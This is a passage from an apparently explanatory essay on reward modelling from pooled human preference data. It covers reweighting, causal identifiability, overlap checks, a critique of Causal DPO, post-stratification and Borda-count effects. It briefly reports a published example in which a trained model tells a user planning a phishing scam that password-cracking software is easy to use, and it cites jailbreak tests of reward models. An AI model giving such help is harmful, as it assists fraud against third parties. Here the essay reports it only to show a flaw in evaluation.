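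Now suppose that 1% of 10,000 comparisons are between B and C, and that all the pairs are fairly evenly matched. The estimated gap between the sources depends on only those 100 comparisons and has a standard error of about 0.2, compared with 0.03 for the gaps within each source. For a small set of responses with separate scores, Pukdee and colleagues use a slightly different definition of connectivity, which can be calculated directly from the comparison frequencies. By that definition, connectivity is 0.04 here and would be 0.78 if B–C comparisons made up a third of the data. The error bound is about 20 times larger when they make up 1% than when they make up a third.

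Language model data is harder to analyse because raters compare responses to the same prompt, and sources often have few prompts in common. The main link between sources is usually the network, which applies what it learned from one prompt to others. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes, classical results on sparse comparisons do not carry over directly. A developer can still calculate connectivity for a simple reward model that takes a weighted sum of fixed text features. If connectivity is low for that model, it will be no higher for a more flexible model that includes the simple one as a special case.

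Pukdee and colleagues trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them on UltraFeedback pairs, which another reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

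SHP has the smallest margins but beats both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which fits its much higher connectivity. However, PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity and a similar margin. Four datasets and one test set are not enough to show that connectivity predicts accuracy in general. I would treat low connectivity as a reason to check a source, not to drop it.

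The way a source forms its pairs can change the size of the learned reward gap between two responses while leaving their ranking correct. Many developers generate $N$ responses to a prompt and pair the best one with one of the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive the resulting reward exactly for a simplified version in which the losing response is a fresh random draw. For a response at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the median, the learned gap is roughly $(N-1)\log(0.9/0.5)$, which is 0.6 when $N$ is 2 and 8.8 when $N$ is 16. Sources with different values of $N$ therefore imply different gaps, and a reward model trained on the pooled data again has to fit a compromise between them.

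A larger $N$ also concentrates the comparisons on the best responses, which lowers connectivity. In an experiment with UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 comparisons with $N=16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with $N=2$, but required twice as many generated responses. On simulated data with 131,072 comparisons, $N=2$ was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than $N=8$. This advantage for $N=2$ did not appear on the UltraFeedback prompts, possibly because the test pairs there covered a narrower range of responses.

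### What weighting can fix

The earlier dataset has 45% A–B comparisons, 45% B–C and 10% A–C, but in this example all three pairs are equally common in the target population. The reward model predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. If a developer counts each A–C comparison 3.33 times and each of the others 0.74 times, the three pairs have equal weight and the prediction falls to 76%. This removes the 13 percentage points of error caused by selection. The remaining 16 points come from the Bradley–Terry model and would be there even with a perfect sample of the target population.

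Other weights could bring the A–C prediction closer to 60%, but they would make at least one of the other two predictions worse. Reweighting also can't supply A–C comparisons if the data contain none.

Ge and colleagues show that weighting is less efficient than ordinary training when all three conditions hold. They also find that when the model is wrong, weighting can be the best method in certain worst cases, provided that no comparison needs an extremely large weight. A developer can get some idea of which situation applies by training twice with different weights on the sources. If the predictions for well-covered pairs change by more than chance would explain, at least one of the three conditions has failed.

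Fixing the remaining 16 points requires a different kind of model. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one wins, without scoring each separately. Such a model can learn 80%, 80% and 60% from any dataset that includes enough of all three pairs. The language model has no single score to maximise, so they train it to produce responses that no alternative policy would beat on average. But a preference model also has to extrapolate to pairs that nobody compared.

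## What the data must contain for a correction to work

Every correction, including weighting, depends on what the pool contains, because it uses the verdicts in the pool to estimate verdicts that are missing from it. A quantity is identifiable if the data and a set of stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a design change's effect on users, which is not identifiable when the only evidence is scores from an automated judge that favours long responses.

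### Three assumptions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt three standard assumptions from causal inference that together make preferences identifiable. A rater's potential verdict $L(x;y,y')$ is 1 if the rater would prefer response $y$ to $y'$ for prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. The rater saw prompt $X$ and responses $Y$ and $Y'$, and the recorded verdict is $L$. The variable $C$ is whatever the data records about the rater, such as a goal.

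| Assumption | Formal statement |
|---|---|
| Consistency | $L = L(X;Y,Y')$ |
| No unrecorded confounders | $L(x;y,y') \perp (X,Y,Y') \mid C$ |
| Overlap | $0 < P(X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y' \mid C=c) < 1$ |

Consistency means the recorded verdict is the one this rater would give on this prompt and these two responses. It fails if the verdict also depends on something missing from the record. If raters favour whichever response is on the left, the same pair has two potential verdicts, one for each layout, and a record without the layout mixes them. UltraFeedback may have a similar problem. GPT-4 scored four responses together, so its verdict on any two may depend on the other two, which the pairwise record omits.

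The assumption of no unrecorded confounders requires that, among raters with the same recorded context, those who saw a pair have the same preferences about it, on average, as those who did not. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, point out that many language benchmarks meet this condition because their builders assigned texts to annotators at random. PRISM may not meet it, because raters wrote their own prompts. Someone who raises a controversial topic may have stronger views on it than someone who would never bring it up, and the survey of raters may capture only some of these differences.

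Overlap means that every kind of rater had some chance of judging every combination of texts. HH-RLHF lacks overlap because raters in each of its two tasks judged only that task's conversations.

If all three assumptions hold, then

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y') \mid C=c] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x,\,Y=y,\,Y'=y',\,C=c].$$

The left side is how often raters of type $c$ would prefer $y$ if all of them judged the pair. The right side is how often those who did judge it preferred $y$. Without unrecorded confounders, the raters who judged the pair can stand in for all raters of that type. Overlap ensures that some raters of that type judged the pair, and consistency lets us use their recorded verdicts. The log-odds of this preference rate then give the reward gap.

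The equation describes comparisons as raters made them, before any filtering on the strength of the preference.

### From texts to features

No dataset can provide literal overlap for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses to a single prompt. A language model that samples at random may give each of them a tiny probability, which satisfies the formula, but nearly all of them will still be missing from the data.

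Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that texts affect the reward only through a smaller set of latent features, meaning features that the data does not record directly. Some describe the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task. Others describe the response in light of the prompt, such as its correctness, style or length. Calling these $Z^X$ and $Z^T$, they replace overlap between texts with overlap between features:

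$$0 < P(Z^X=z^X,\; Z^T=z^T,\; Z'^T=z'^T \mid C=c) < 1.$$

The preference rate for a new pair is then the average verdict on earlier pairs with the same features. In the raspberry example, the relevant features might be whether a comment answers the question and whether it is charming. To predict how voters would judge a charming answer about cherry stones, we would need verdicts on other charming answers, but not on that exact text.

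The correction works only if the features include everything that affects the reward. If charm is missing from the features, the stain comment's score of 166 looks like evidence that voters don't mind an irrelevant reply. Features of the prompt matter too, even though both responses share them. A good summary should be more concise than a good story, so the effect of conciseness on the reward depends on the task.

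The features also have to vary separately, but complete answers are rarely brief, and answers to professional questions are rarely informal. If two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects. Nobody can list and label every relevant feature, so a model has to learn them from the texts, and it may learn length or formatting instead.

A longer list of features is more likely to be complete, but it makes overlap less likely. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) describe the same tradeoff in other observational studies in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Recording more about each patient makes a missing confounder less likely, but it also makes it easier to predict which treatment the patient received.

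Lin and colleagues quantify this trade-off for text. They estimate how one attribute, such as humour, affects readers when the rest of the text stays the same. Any summary of the rest leaves something out, and the resulting bias satisfies

$$\text{bias}^2 \le \sigma^2\,\nu^2\,C_Y^2\,C_D^2.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared error of an outcome model that uses the summary, and $\nu^2$ measures how poor the overlap is. The two constants are the analyst's assumptions about how much the omitted information could matter. If the attribute is present half the time whatever the rest of the text is like, $\nu^2$ is 4. If the summary always predicts the attribute's presence or absence with 99% certainty, $\nu^2$ is about 101. A detailed summary, such as a language model's embedding, tends to lower $\sigma^2$ but raise $\nu^2$.

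### Correlated features in UltraFeedback

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much correlated features harm an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. They defined an artificial true reward as a weighted sum of two UltraFeedback ratings, with one quarter of the weight on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction-following. They labeled the response with the higher reward as preferred and broke ties at random.

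They then selected four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. For every pair, they measured how far the first response was ahead of the second on each of the two features, and they varied the correlation between these gaps from 0 to 0.9 across the sets. The reward model was a small network on top of fixed text embeddings from Llama-3-8B. They trained it on the texts and verdicts but not the ratings.

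| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in distribution (same correlation) | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy out of distribution (features in conflict) | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

In each out-of-distribution test pair, one response was more truthful and the other was better at following instructions. These pairs are harder for the reward model even with uncorrelated training data, so the fall in accuracy from 64.5% to 57.8% is more informative than the gap between the two rows. In-distribution accuracy fell by only 1.7 percentage points, so a developer who tested only on held-out comparisons from the same pool would barely notice the problem.

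Pairs in which the features conflict are the ones that reveal their relative weights. When one response is better on both, it wins whatever the weights are. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of conflicting pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

which is 50% when $\rho$ is 0 but only 14% when it is 0.9. The correlation across the whole of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the results for 0.6 are close to what a developer would get by using the dataset as it is. None of the four training sets strictly violates overlap, and with unlimited data the reward model could still learn the right weights.

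### Goals and prompts in HH-RLHF

The second experiment included a case with no overlap. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier added synthetic labels to HH-RLHF so that each comparison was judged on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to control how often the rater's goal matched the type of prompt. The data had the same structure as the original dataset when the two always matched, and goal and prompt type were unrelated when they matched half the time.

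They trained three reward models at each setting, on 30,000 comparisons divided equally between the two goals:

- The base model was a single network that took the text embedding and the rater's goal as input.
- The multihead model first turned the embedding into a representation without using the goal, then scored it with a separate network for each goal.
- The adversarial model added a network that tried to predict the goal from the representation. Training adjusted the representation to make this prediction fail, with the aim of removing clues about the prompt type while keeping the features that affect the reward.

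The table gives their accuracy on unseen comparisons.

| Matches in training | Mismatched: base | Mismatched: multihead | Mismatched: adversarial | Matched: base | Matched: multihead | Matched: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
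| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

When goal and prompt type always matched in training, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched cases, and the adversarial model did worst. When 10% of the training comparisons were mismatched, the adversarial model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the base model. The adversarial design made better use of a few mismatched comparisons, but it still needed them in the training data.

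Removing clues about the prompt type could also harm performance, since what makes a response good sometimes depends on the task. The adversarial model showed no sign of this here, doing at least as well as the others on matched cases.

The experiment was easier than most real problems because the models had the rater's goal for every comparison. Since this confounder was recorded, the failure at 100% came only from missing overlap. When the goal isn't recorded, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices, which might reveal it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) learns rewards from comparisons that include such explanations, but between sequences of actions rather than chatbot responses.

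The labels are also synthetic, so accuracy on mismatched cases measures agreement with those labels rather than with people. The models did 1 to 3 points worse on mismatched cases even when goal and prompt type were unrelated, so some of the gap at other settings may not come from confounding.

### Whether several sources can help

The three assumptions are sufficient for identifying preferences but not necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that weaker ones may be enough when data comes from several environments, and they leave multiple datasets to future work.

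A second source could help if its pairs differ in a feature that the first source's pairs don't. Suppose the responses in each pair from one source differ only in truthfulness, while those from another differ only in instruction-following. We can't estimate how much raters value both features from either source alone, but we can from the pool, provided the raters in both sources have the same preferences. If they don't, the reward learned from the pool combines one group's weight on truthfulness with the other group's weight on instruction-following, and may represent neither group.

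Later theoretical results also depend on what the sources have in common. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that data from several environments can identify the features that determine the reward. The theorem requires that the environments differ only in irrelevant features, such as length, and that these features vary enough between them. The relevant features must be equally common in every environment and affect the reward in the same way.

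Preference pools are unlikely to meet these conditions, because their sources differ in both raters and response quality. A method that looked for features with the same distribution in every source could discard correctness because better language models wrote the responses in one source. Yang and colleagues' experiments do not settle this question, since they trained each reward model on a single dataset and their method does not use source labels.

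Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, rely on differences between raters. In their model, each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the latent features. If one rater cares about features 1 to 4 and another about features 3 to 5, the shared features are 3 and 4. They prove that data from sufficiently varied raters can identify the shared features. These are exactly the legitimate features if every rater cares about all the legitimate features and no irrelevant feature influences every rater.

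The second condition is doubtful for a feature like length, which may sway nearly all raters. The theorem also requires at least as many independent sets of weights as there are features. If a pool records only which of eight sources each comparison came from, and we treat each source as one rater, the pool could meet this requirement for at most eight features. Ng and colleagues did not test this approach in their experiments, which covered the easier case where the irrelevant feature is known.

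In theory, a correction can rely on weaker assumptions when the data come from several sources, but there is not yet good evidence that existing pools meet the conditions this requires. Sources that share prompts or responses are more promising, because an analyst can check whether their raters agree.

### Checking overlap with a classifier

A developer can check for poor overlap between sources by training a classifier to guess which source a comparison came from, using only the prompt and responses. If the classifier is nearly always right, each source contains texts that almost never appear in the others. The ratings in one source then provide little evidence about how its raters would judge texts from another.

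D'Amour and colleagues make this precise for two groups. Let $e$ be the probability that a comparison with given features came from the first source. Strict overlap requires $e$ to stay between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some positive $\eta$. The best possible classifier always picks the likelier source, so it is right with probability $\max(e, 1-e)$, which is at most $1-\eta$. If a classifier reaches 99% accuracy, $\eta$ can be no more than 0.01, and some comparisons in the pool have a 1% or smaller chance of coming from the less likely source.

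Classifiers can often identify the source of a text with high accuracy. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a response, and it was right 97.1% of the time. For some pairs of chatbots, accuracy reached 99.9%. In a test with four smaller models, it stayed above 90% when the prompts limited the length of responses or banned formatting. Accuracy was only 59.8% for four sizes of the same model, where guessing would give 25%. Datasets can be just as easy to distinguish. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), a classifier was 98.25% accurate at identifying which of six sources a piece of pretraining text came from, although one of the six was computer code.

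A near-perfect classifier may be relying on features that do not affect the reward, such as a chatbot's habit of opening with "Certainly!". Gui and Veitch (2022) discuss a similar problem in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, where they estimate whether a polite email gets a faster reply. The text determines whether an email is polite, so adjusting for the whole text appears to make overlap impossible. They instead predict the reply time twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude, and adjust only for these two predictions. They can then check whether both polite and rude emails occur at similar predicted values.

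A developer could adapt this by training a reward model on each source, scoring every response with all of them, and giving the classifier only those scores. If the classifier still identifies the source easily, the problem is probably real. If it can't, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because each reward model has to extrapolate to the other sources' texts and may score them wrongly.

Average accuracy can also hide a lack of overlap for some kinds of prompt. Suppose two sources have 10,000 comparisons each. The first contains only everyday requests, while the second contains 8,000 similar requests and 2,000 red-team prompts. The best classifier predicts the source correctly only 60% of the time, even though the sources have no overlap on red-team prompts. A check for overlap should therefore include the distribution of predicted probabilities in each source, especially near 0 and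 1, as *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2021) recommends for treatment groups. Reading the comparisons at those extremes shows which kinds of text are missing.

A source classifier's probabilities become unreliable when the sources are very different. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still give poor estimates of how much likelier an example is under one distribution than the other. This happened once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions exceeded about 20 nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. Weights based on such a classifier's probabilities would be unstable or wrong. Long texts can easily reach that level of divergence. A 400-token response reaches 20 nats if each token adds just 0.05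 nats of evidence about its source. By comparison, two equally large sources with $\eta=0.01$ can differ by at most 4.5 nats.

Some predictions need overlap in only one direction. To predict how people seeking help would judge answers to red-team prompts, a developer needs some of their verdicts on such prompts, but does not need red-teamers' verdicts on recipes. If the help-seekers' verdicts are missing, the developer can collect them or exclude red-team prompts from the target population for help-seekers.

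## Adjusting for recorded tasks, sources and rater groups

When a pool has overlap and records the confounder, the correction is the same calculation as in the kidney stone example. An analyst estimates how often raters prefer each response within each level of the confounder, then averages those rates, weighting each level by its share of the target population. In the earlier jargon example, experts make up a tenth of the target population, so the raw 60% preference for jargon becomes 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30%, or 36%.

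Statisticians call this backdoor adjustment. For a confounder $U$ with levels $u$, the formula is

$$P\big(L=1 \mid do(x,y,y')\big)=\sum_u P(L=1\mid x,y,y',u)\;p(u).$$

The $do$ on the left means that we choose the texts and show them to everyone, regardless of who would normally have seen them. Ordinary training replaces $p(u)$ with $p(u\mid x,y,y')$, the mix of people who judged that pair. The formula is valid if $U$ accounts for every common cause of the texts and the verdict, and if nothing in $U$ is caused by the texts.

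The analyst chooses $p(u)$ in the formula. For age groups, the shares can come from a census or from a product's user records. Shares for sources are harder to choose, because a 43% share for UltraFeedback doesn't correspond to a share of any population. To adjust for source, the analyst has to decide what each source represents, and whether GPT-4's ratings should count at all in an average of human preferences.

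The shares may also need to vary with the prompt. If experts ask most of the questions about rare diseases, and the developer wants to please whoever asks, experts should have a large share for those questions. The pool's mix of raters may then be closer to the target than a uniform mix.

### Causal Direct Preference Optimization

Le and colleagues apply backdoor adjustment to DPO, using the confounders from their causal graphs (the task in HH-RLHF and the forum in SHP). They call the result Causal Direct Preference Optimization (CDPO). Each training step works as follows:

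1. Draw a batch of comparisons.
2. Draw several confounder values at random, with every value equally likely. HH-RLHF has only two, and for SHP the main experiments drew four of the 18 forums.
3. Insert each value into every prompt in the batch and compute the DPO loss on the recorded verdict.
4. Average the losses and update the language model.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B, the largest of three language models tested. Reward accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response a higher reward. The win rate is how often a judge model, the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rates the trained model's response above the preferred response in the dataset. β-DPO is a variant of DPO that adapts to the quality of each batch.

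| | DPO | β-DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy, SHP | 58.6% | 55.9% | 64.5% |
| Reward accuracy, HH-RLHF | 60.2% | 59.0% | 62.9% |
| Win rate, SHP | 55.0% | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| Win rate, HH-RLHF | 58.2% | 59.9% | 57.5% |

CDPO had the highest reward accuracy on both datasets for all three models. Its win rate on HH-RLHF was lower than both baselines' with one judge but slightly higher with another (58.3%, against 58.0% for β-DPO and 56.6% for DPO).

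Adjustment probably does not explain these gains, because the algorithm draws the confounder values independently of each comparison's source. A vote from the cooking forum can be labeled during training as coming from an anthropology forum. Suppose voters in one forum prefer long answers to a certain kind of question 80% of the time, and voters in another prefer them 20% of the time. If three quarters of the comparisons come from the first forum, the pooled rate is 65%.

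| | Learned for forum 1 | Learned for forum 2 | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison keeps its own forum's name | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Forum names drawn at random | 65% | 65% | 65% |

When forum names are assigned to comparisons at random, each name covers the same mixture, so the model can't learn how the forums differ. It learns the same rate as ordinary DPO.

A related problem is that the backdoor formula averages probabilities, but CDPO's loss function averages their logarithms. Le and colleagues prove that this gives a bound on the intended loss, which is exact when preferences are the same at every level of the confounder and loose when they differ. For example, predicting 80% for one forum and 20% for the other gives an average loss of 0.92, while predicting 50% for both gives 0.69, even though both pairs average to 50%. The loss therefore favours identical predictions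 for every forum, but adjustment needs predictions that can differ between forums.

The higher accuracy could have other causes. The algorithm averages each response's reward over the inserted values, which may reduce noise as averaging several models does. Inserting meaningless words instead of forum names would test this. Le and colleagues instead varied the number of forums drawn, and accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B showed no trend (63.3% with two, 64.5% with four and 62.9% with six). Some of the difference may also be due to chance. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 comparisons. If so, CDPO's lead over DPO in the table is 15 comparisons on SHP and seven on HH-RLHF, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

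A larger gain would still be weak evidence of successful adjustment, because the held-out comparisons went through the same selection as the training data. In the jargon example, a correctly adjusted model ranks the plain answer first, since 64% of the target population prefers it. But the plain answer wins only 40% of the held-out comparisons, so the adjusted model would score 40% on this pair and the biased model 60%.

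Another weakness is that the win rates measure only helpfulness, although CDPO is supposed to average helpfulness and harmlessness. The judge is instructed to choose the more helpful response, even for prompts from the harmlessness task. In one published example, a user planning a phishing scam asks whether password-cracking software is easy to use. CDPO's model answers that it is, and the judge chooses that response.

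CDPO's equal weights are also a choice of target. On SHP, an anthropology forum's voters count as much on a cooking question as the cooking forum's own voters. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness task gets half the weight on a request for a poem. Some developers might want equal weights, but the causal argument does not require them.

A sound version would train a model on each comparison together with its own task or forum, predict the verdict under every task or forum, and average the predictions, weighting each by that task or forum's share of the target. Some of those predictions would be extrapolations, because SHP's forums don't overlap with one another, and neither do HH-RLHF's two tasks.

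### Reweighting raters

Survey researchers use the same method when the people who answer a poll differ from the public. They call it post-stratification. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapt it to training data. Each rater in group $s$ gets the weight

$$w_s=\frac{P_s}{S_s},$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the population and $S_s$ is its share of the raters. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B:

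| | Under 55 | 55 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Prefer A | 63 (70%) | 3 (30%) | 66 (66%) |
| Share of target population | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Weight per rater | 0.67 | 4 | |
| Weighted preference for A | | | 54% |

Each older rater now counts as much as six younger ones. This weighting corrects the age mix but raises the standard error from 4.7 to 6.5 percentage points, because 40% of the estimate now depends on ten people.

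Multilevel regression with post-stratification reduces this noise. It fits a model that moves each group's estimate towards the overall rate, moving small groups further, and then weights the estimates by population share. If the overall rate counts as ten extra verdicts in each group, the older group's estimate rises from 30% to 48%, the younger group's barely changes, and the final figure is 61%. This is less noisy than 54% but closer to the uncorrected 66%, so it will be too high if older people prefer B by a wide margin. A full analysis uses the differences between groups across the whole dataset to estimate how far to move each group's estimate.

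The method helps little with only two groups. It is more useful when the data divides into dozens of small cells, such as combinations of age, education and region. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) notes that the method can handle more variables and interactions than standard weighting, but the variables must predict the outcome well. For example, matching a pool to the census on gender does not correct selection bias in a preference that depends on expertise.

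Pollsters have also used the method on merged data. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) reanalyses a study of support for same-sex marriage that combined five national polls from 2004. Those polls had consistently coded questions, which is rare among preference datasets.

In training, a developer can multiply each comparison's loss by its rater's weight. Eckman and colleagues instead duplicated labels from the underrepresented group. They simulated a population split equally between people more and less likely to call a tweet offensive, then removed half of the more sensitive group's labels. A classifier trained on these unbalanced labels predicted probabilities less accurately than one trained on the balanced labels, and duplication largely restored the accuracy. The F1 score, which measures only the final yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed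 between the datasets. For reward models, this suggests checking predicted preference rates as well as how often the model predicts the preferred response. For hate speech, a rarer label, duplication clearly helped only on ambiguous tweets. The simulation also favoured duplication, because the recorded groups were exactly the ones that disagreed.

### Matching raters to a stated population

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used multilevel regression with post-stratification to rank 28 language models. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, estimated an overall skill for each language model plus adjustments for raters' age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the adjustments by census shares. Age mattered most, with a language model's rank in one age group differing from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics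 and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over. A pool with mostly young raters could therefore teach a reward model preferences that older users do not share.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) reweighted training data directly in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They set quotas to match US adults on seven characteristics, including religion and education. An algorithm for selecting citizens' assemblies then gave each of 1,394 PRISM raters a probability of joining a 145-person panel that met the quotas. One version of DPO weighted every rater's comparisons by that probability, while another used only the comparisons from one panel drawn at random. GPT-5.2 judged the resulting models' answers against principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write.

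The weighted version beat ordinary DPO trained on all the data 52.0% of the time, and the panel version did so 61.8% of the time. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the average of the panel objective over all possible panels. Both versions therefore target the same population, so something else must explain the difference between them. The panel may have been a lucky draw, or repeated training on a tenth of the data may have helped. Shortening the panel's training reduced its lead only slightly. The study did not include a model trained on 145 raters chosen without quotas, which would be a useful comparison.

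Even the 2-point gain may not come from demographic weighting, because the weighted version also removed the extra influence of raters who had supplied more comparisons. The panel also matched the population loosely. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the US, and its quotas covered one characteristic at a time, so it could have the right numbers of older people and graduates but the wrong number of older graduates.

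Averaging evaluation results involves the same choice of target. Imai and colleagues compared averages that weight every comparison equally with averages that weight every education group equally. Smaller groups tended to do worse than either average, and weighting comparisons equally largely hid this. Weighting groups equally makes them visible, but it gives a group with 2% of the population the same weight as one with 40%.

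Recorded characteristics can be correlated with other differences in the data. For example, giving more weight to Community Alignment's raters with the least formal education also gives more weight to whatever else set their recruitment wave apart.

### Unrecorded groups and the Borda count

If the data does not record a rater's group, the reward model averages over the groups anyway. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the verdict but is not an input to the reward model hidden context. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally common, the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda count:

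$$\mathrm{BC}(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{A}}P(y\succ y').$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $P(y\succ y')$ is the preference rate across all hidden groups together, so the Borda count is a response's average win rate. It is named after a voting rule that scores candidates by how many rivals each voter ranks below them.

This can differ from the ranking by average reward, because a vote records which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users have high incomes and give information about the grant a reward 1 point lower than other content, while the other 20% give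 it a reward 6 points higher.

| | High income (80%) | Low income (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for grant information, relative to other content | −1 | +6 | +0.4 |
| Chance of preferring grant information | 27% | 99.8% | 41% |

Including the information gives a higher average reward, but 59% of verdicts are against it, so the reward model learns to score leaving it out higher. Post-stratification would not help, because the raters already match the users exactly.

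The two rankings agree if the groups' disagreements follow the same pattern for every response. They can diverge when one response divides people much more than the others, as the grant information does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction.

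If the groups are recorded, a developer can fit a reward for each one and average these rewards instead of the preference rates. Petrova and colleagues do something similar when they average skill scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted average is the only way to combine the groups' rewards that gives a well-defined ranking. Maximising the reward of the worst-off group, for example, fails because comparisons don't determine each group's zero point.

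Averaging rewards requires a further assumption about their scale. The Bradley–Terry model estimates a large reward gap when a group's verdicts are consistent. The group may care a great deal, or its members may just read carefully and rarely click the wrong button. The data are consistent with both explanations, so averaging rewards may give careful raters extra influence.

### When one average is the wrong target

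An experiment on the HH-RLHF dataset shows why a developer might not want an average at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half of the dataset and on both halves together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
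|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

In the combined model, a harmful answer can still score well if it is very helpful. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained a model that predicts a range of rewards for each response, and scored responses by the low end of that range, so a response has to do reasonably well on both goals. The best version scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. When the task is recorded, a developer can instead train a separate reward model for each goal and set an explicit rule, such as rejecting any response below a safety threshold.

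An average can also favour a response that few people want. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The Borda count puts medium summaries first, even though they have the lowest average reward. Asking users what length they want would serve them better than any single ranking.

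On contested questions, the aim may be to reflect the range of opinion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a city where 50% of people want many more car-free streets, 30% want them with exemptions and 20% want no change. A chatbot could describe all three positions, argue from whichever one the user specifies, or give each answer in proportion to its support. Maximising a single averaged reward tends to produce one answer for everyone. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim to give each group influence in proportion to its size, even when the groups aren't recorded, by working out which group sizes are consistent with the comparisons.

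Changing the training method can also limit the harm from averaging. Gölz and colleagues show that training a language model so that its responses are preferred at least half the time against any alternative, as Munos and colleagues do, gives the best possible worst-case guarantee on average satisfaction. However, when each user supplies only one comparison, some loss is still unavoidable in the worst case.

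Whether raters should represent the public depends on why developers consult them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons. If raters merely extend the designers' judgement, their demographics do not matter in themselves. If they provide evidence that designers lack, the best raters are those who know the answer. If they have the authority to decide how the chatbot should behave, representation is a matter of fairness. A pool may need different target groups of raters for different prompts, such as doctors for drug interactions and a cross-section of the public for political questions.

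### Consequences of the responses

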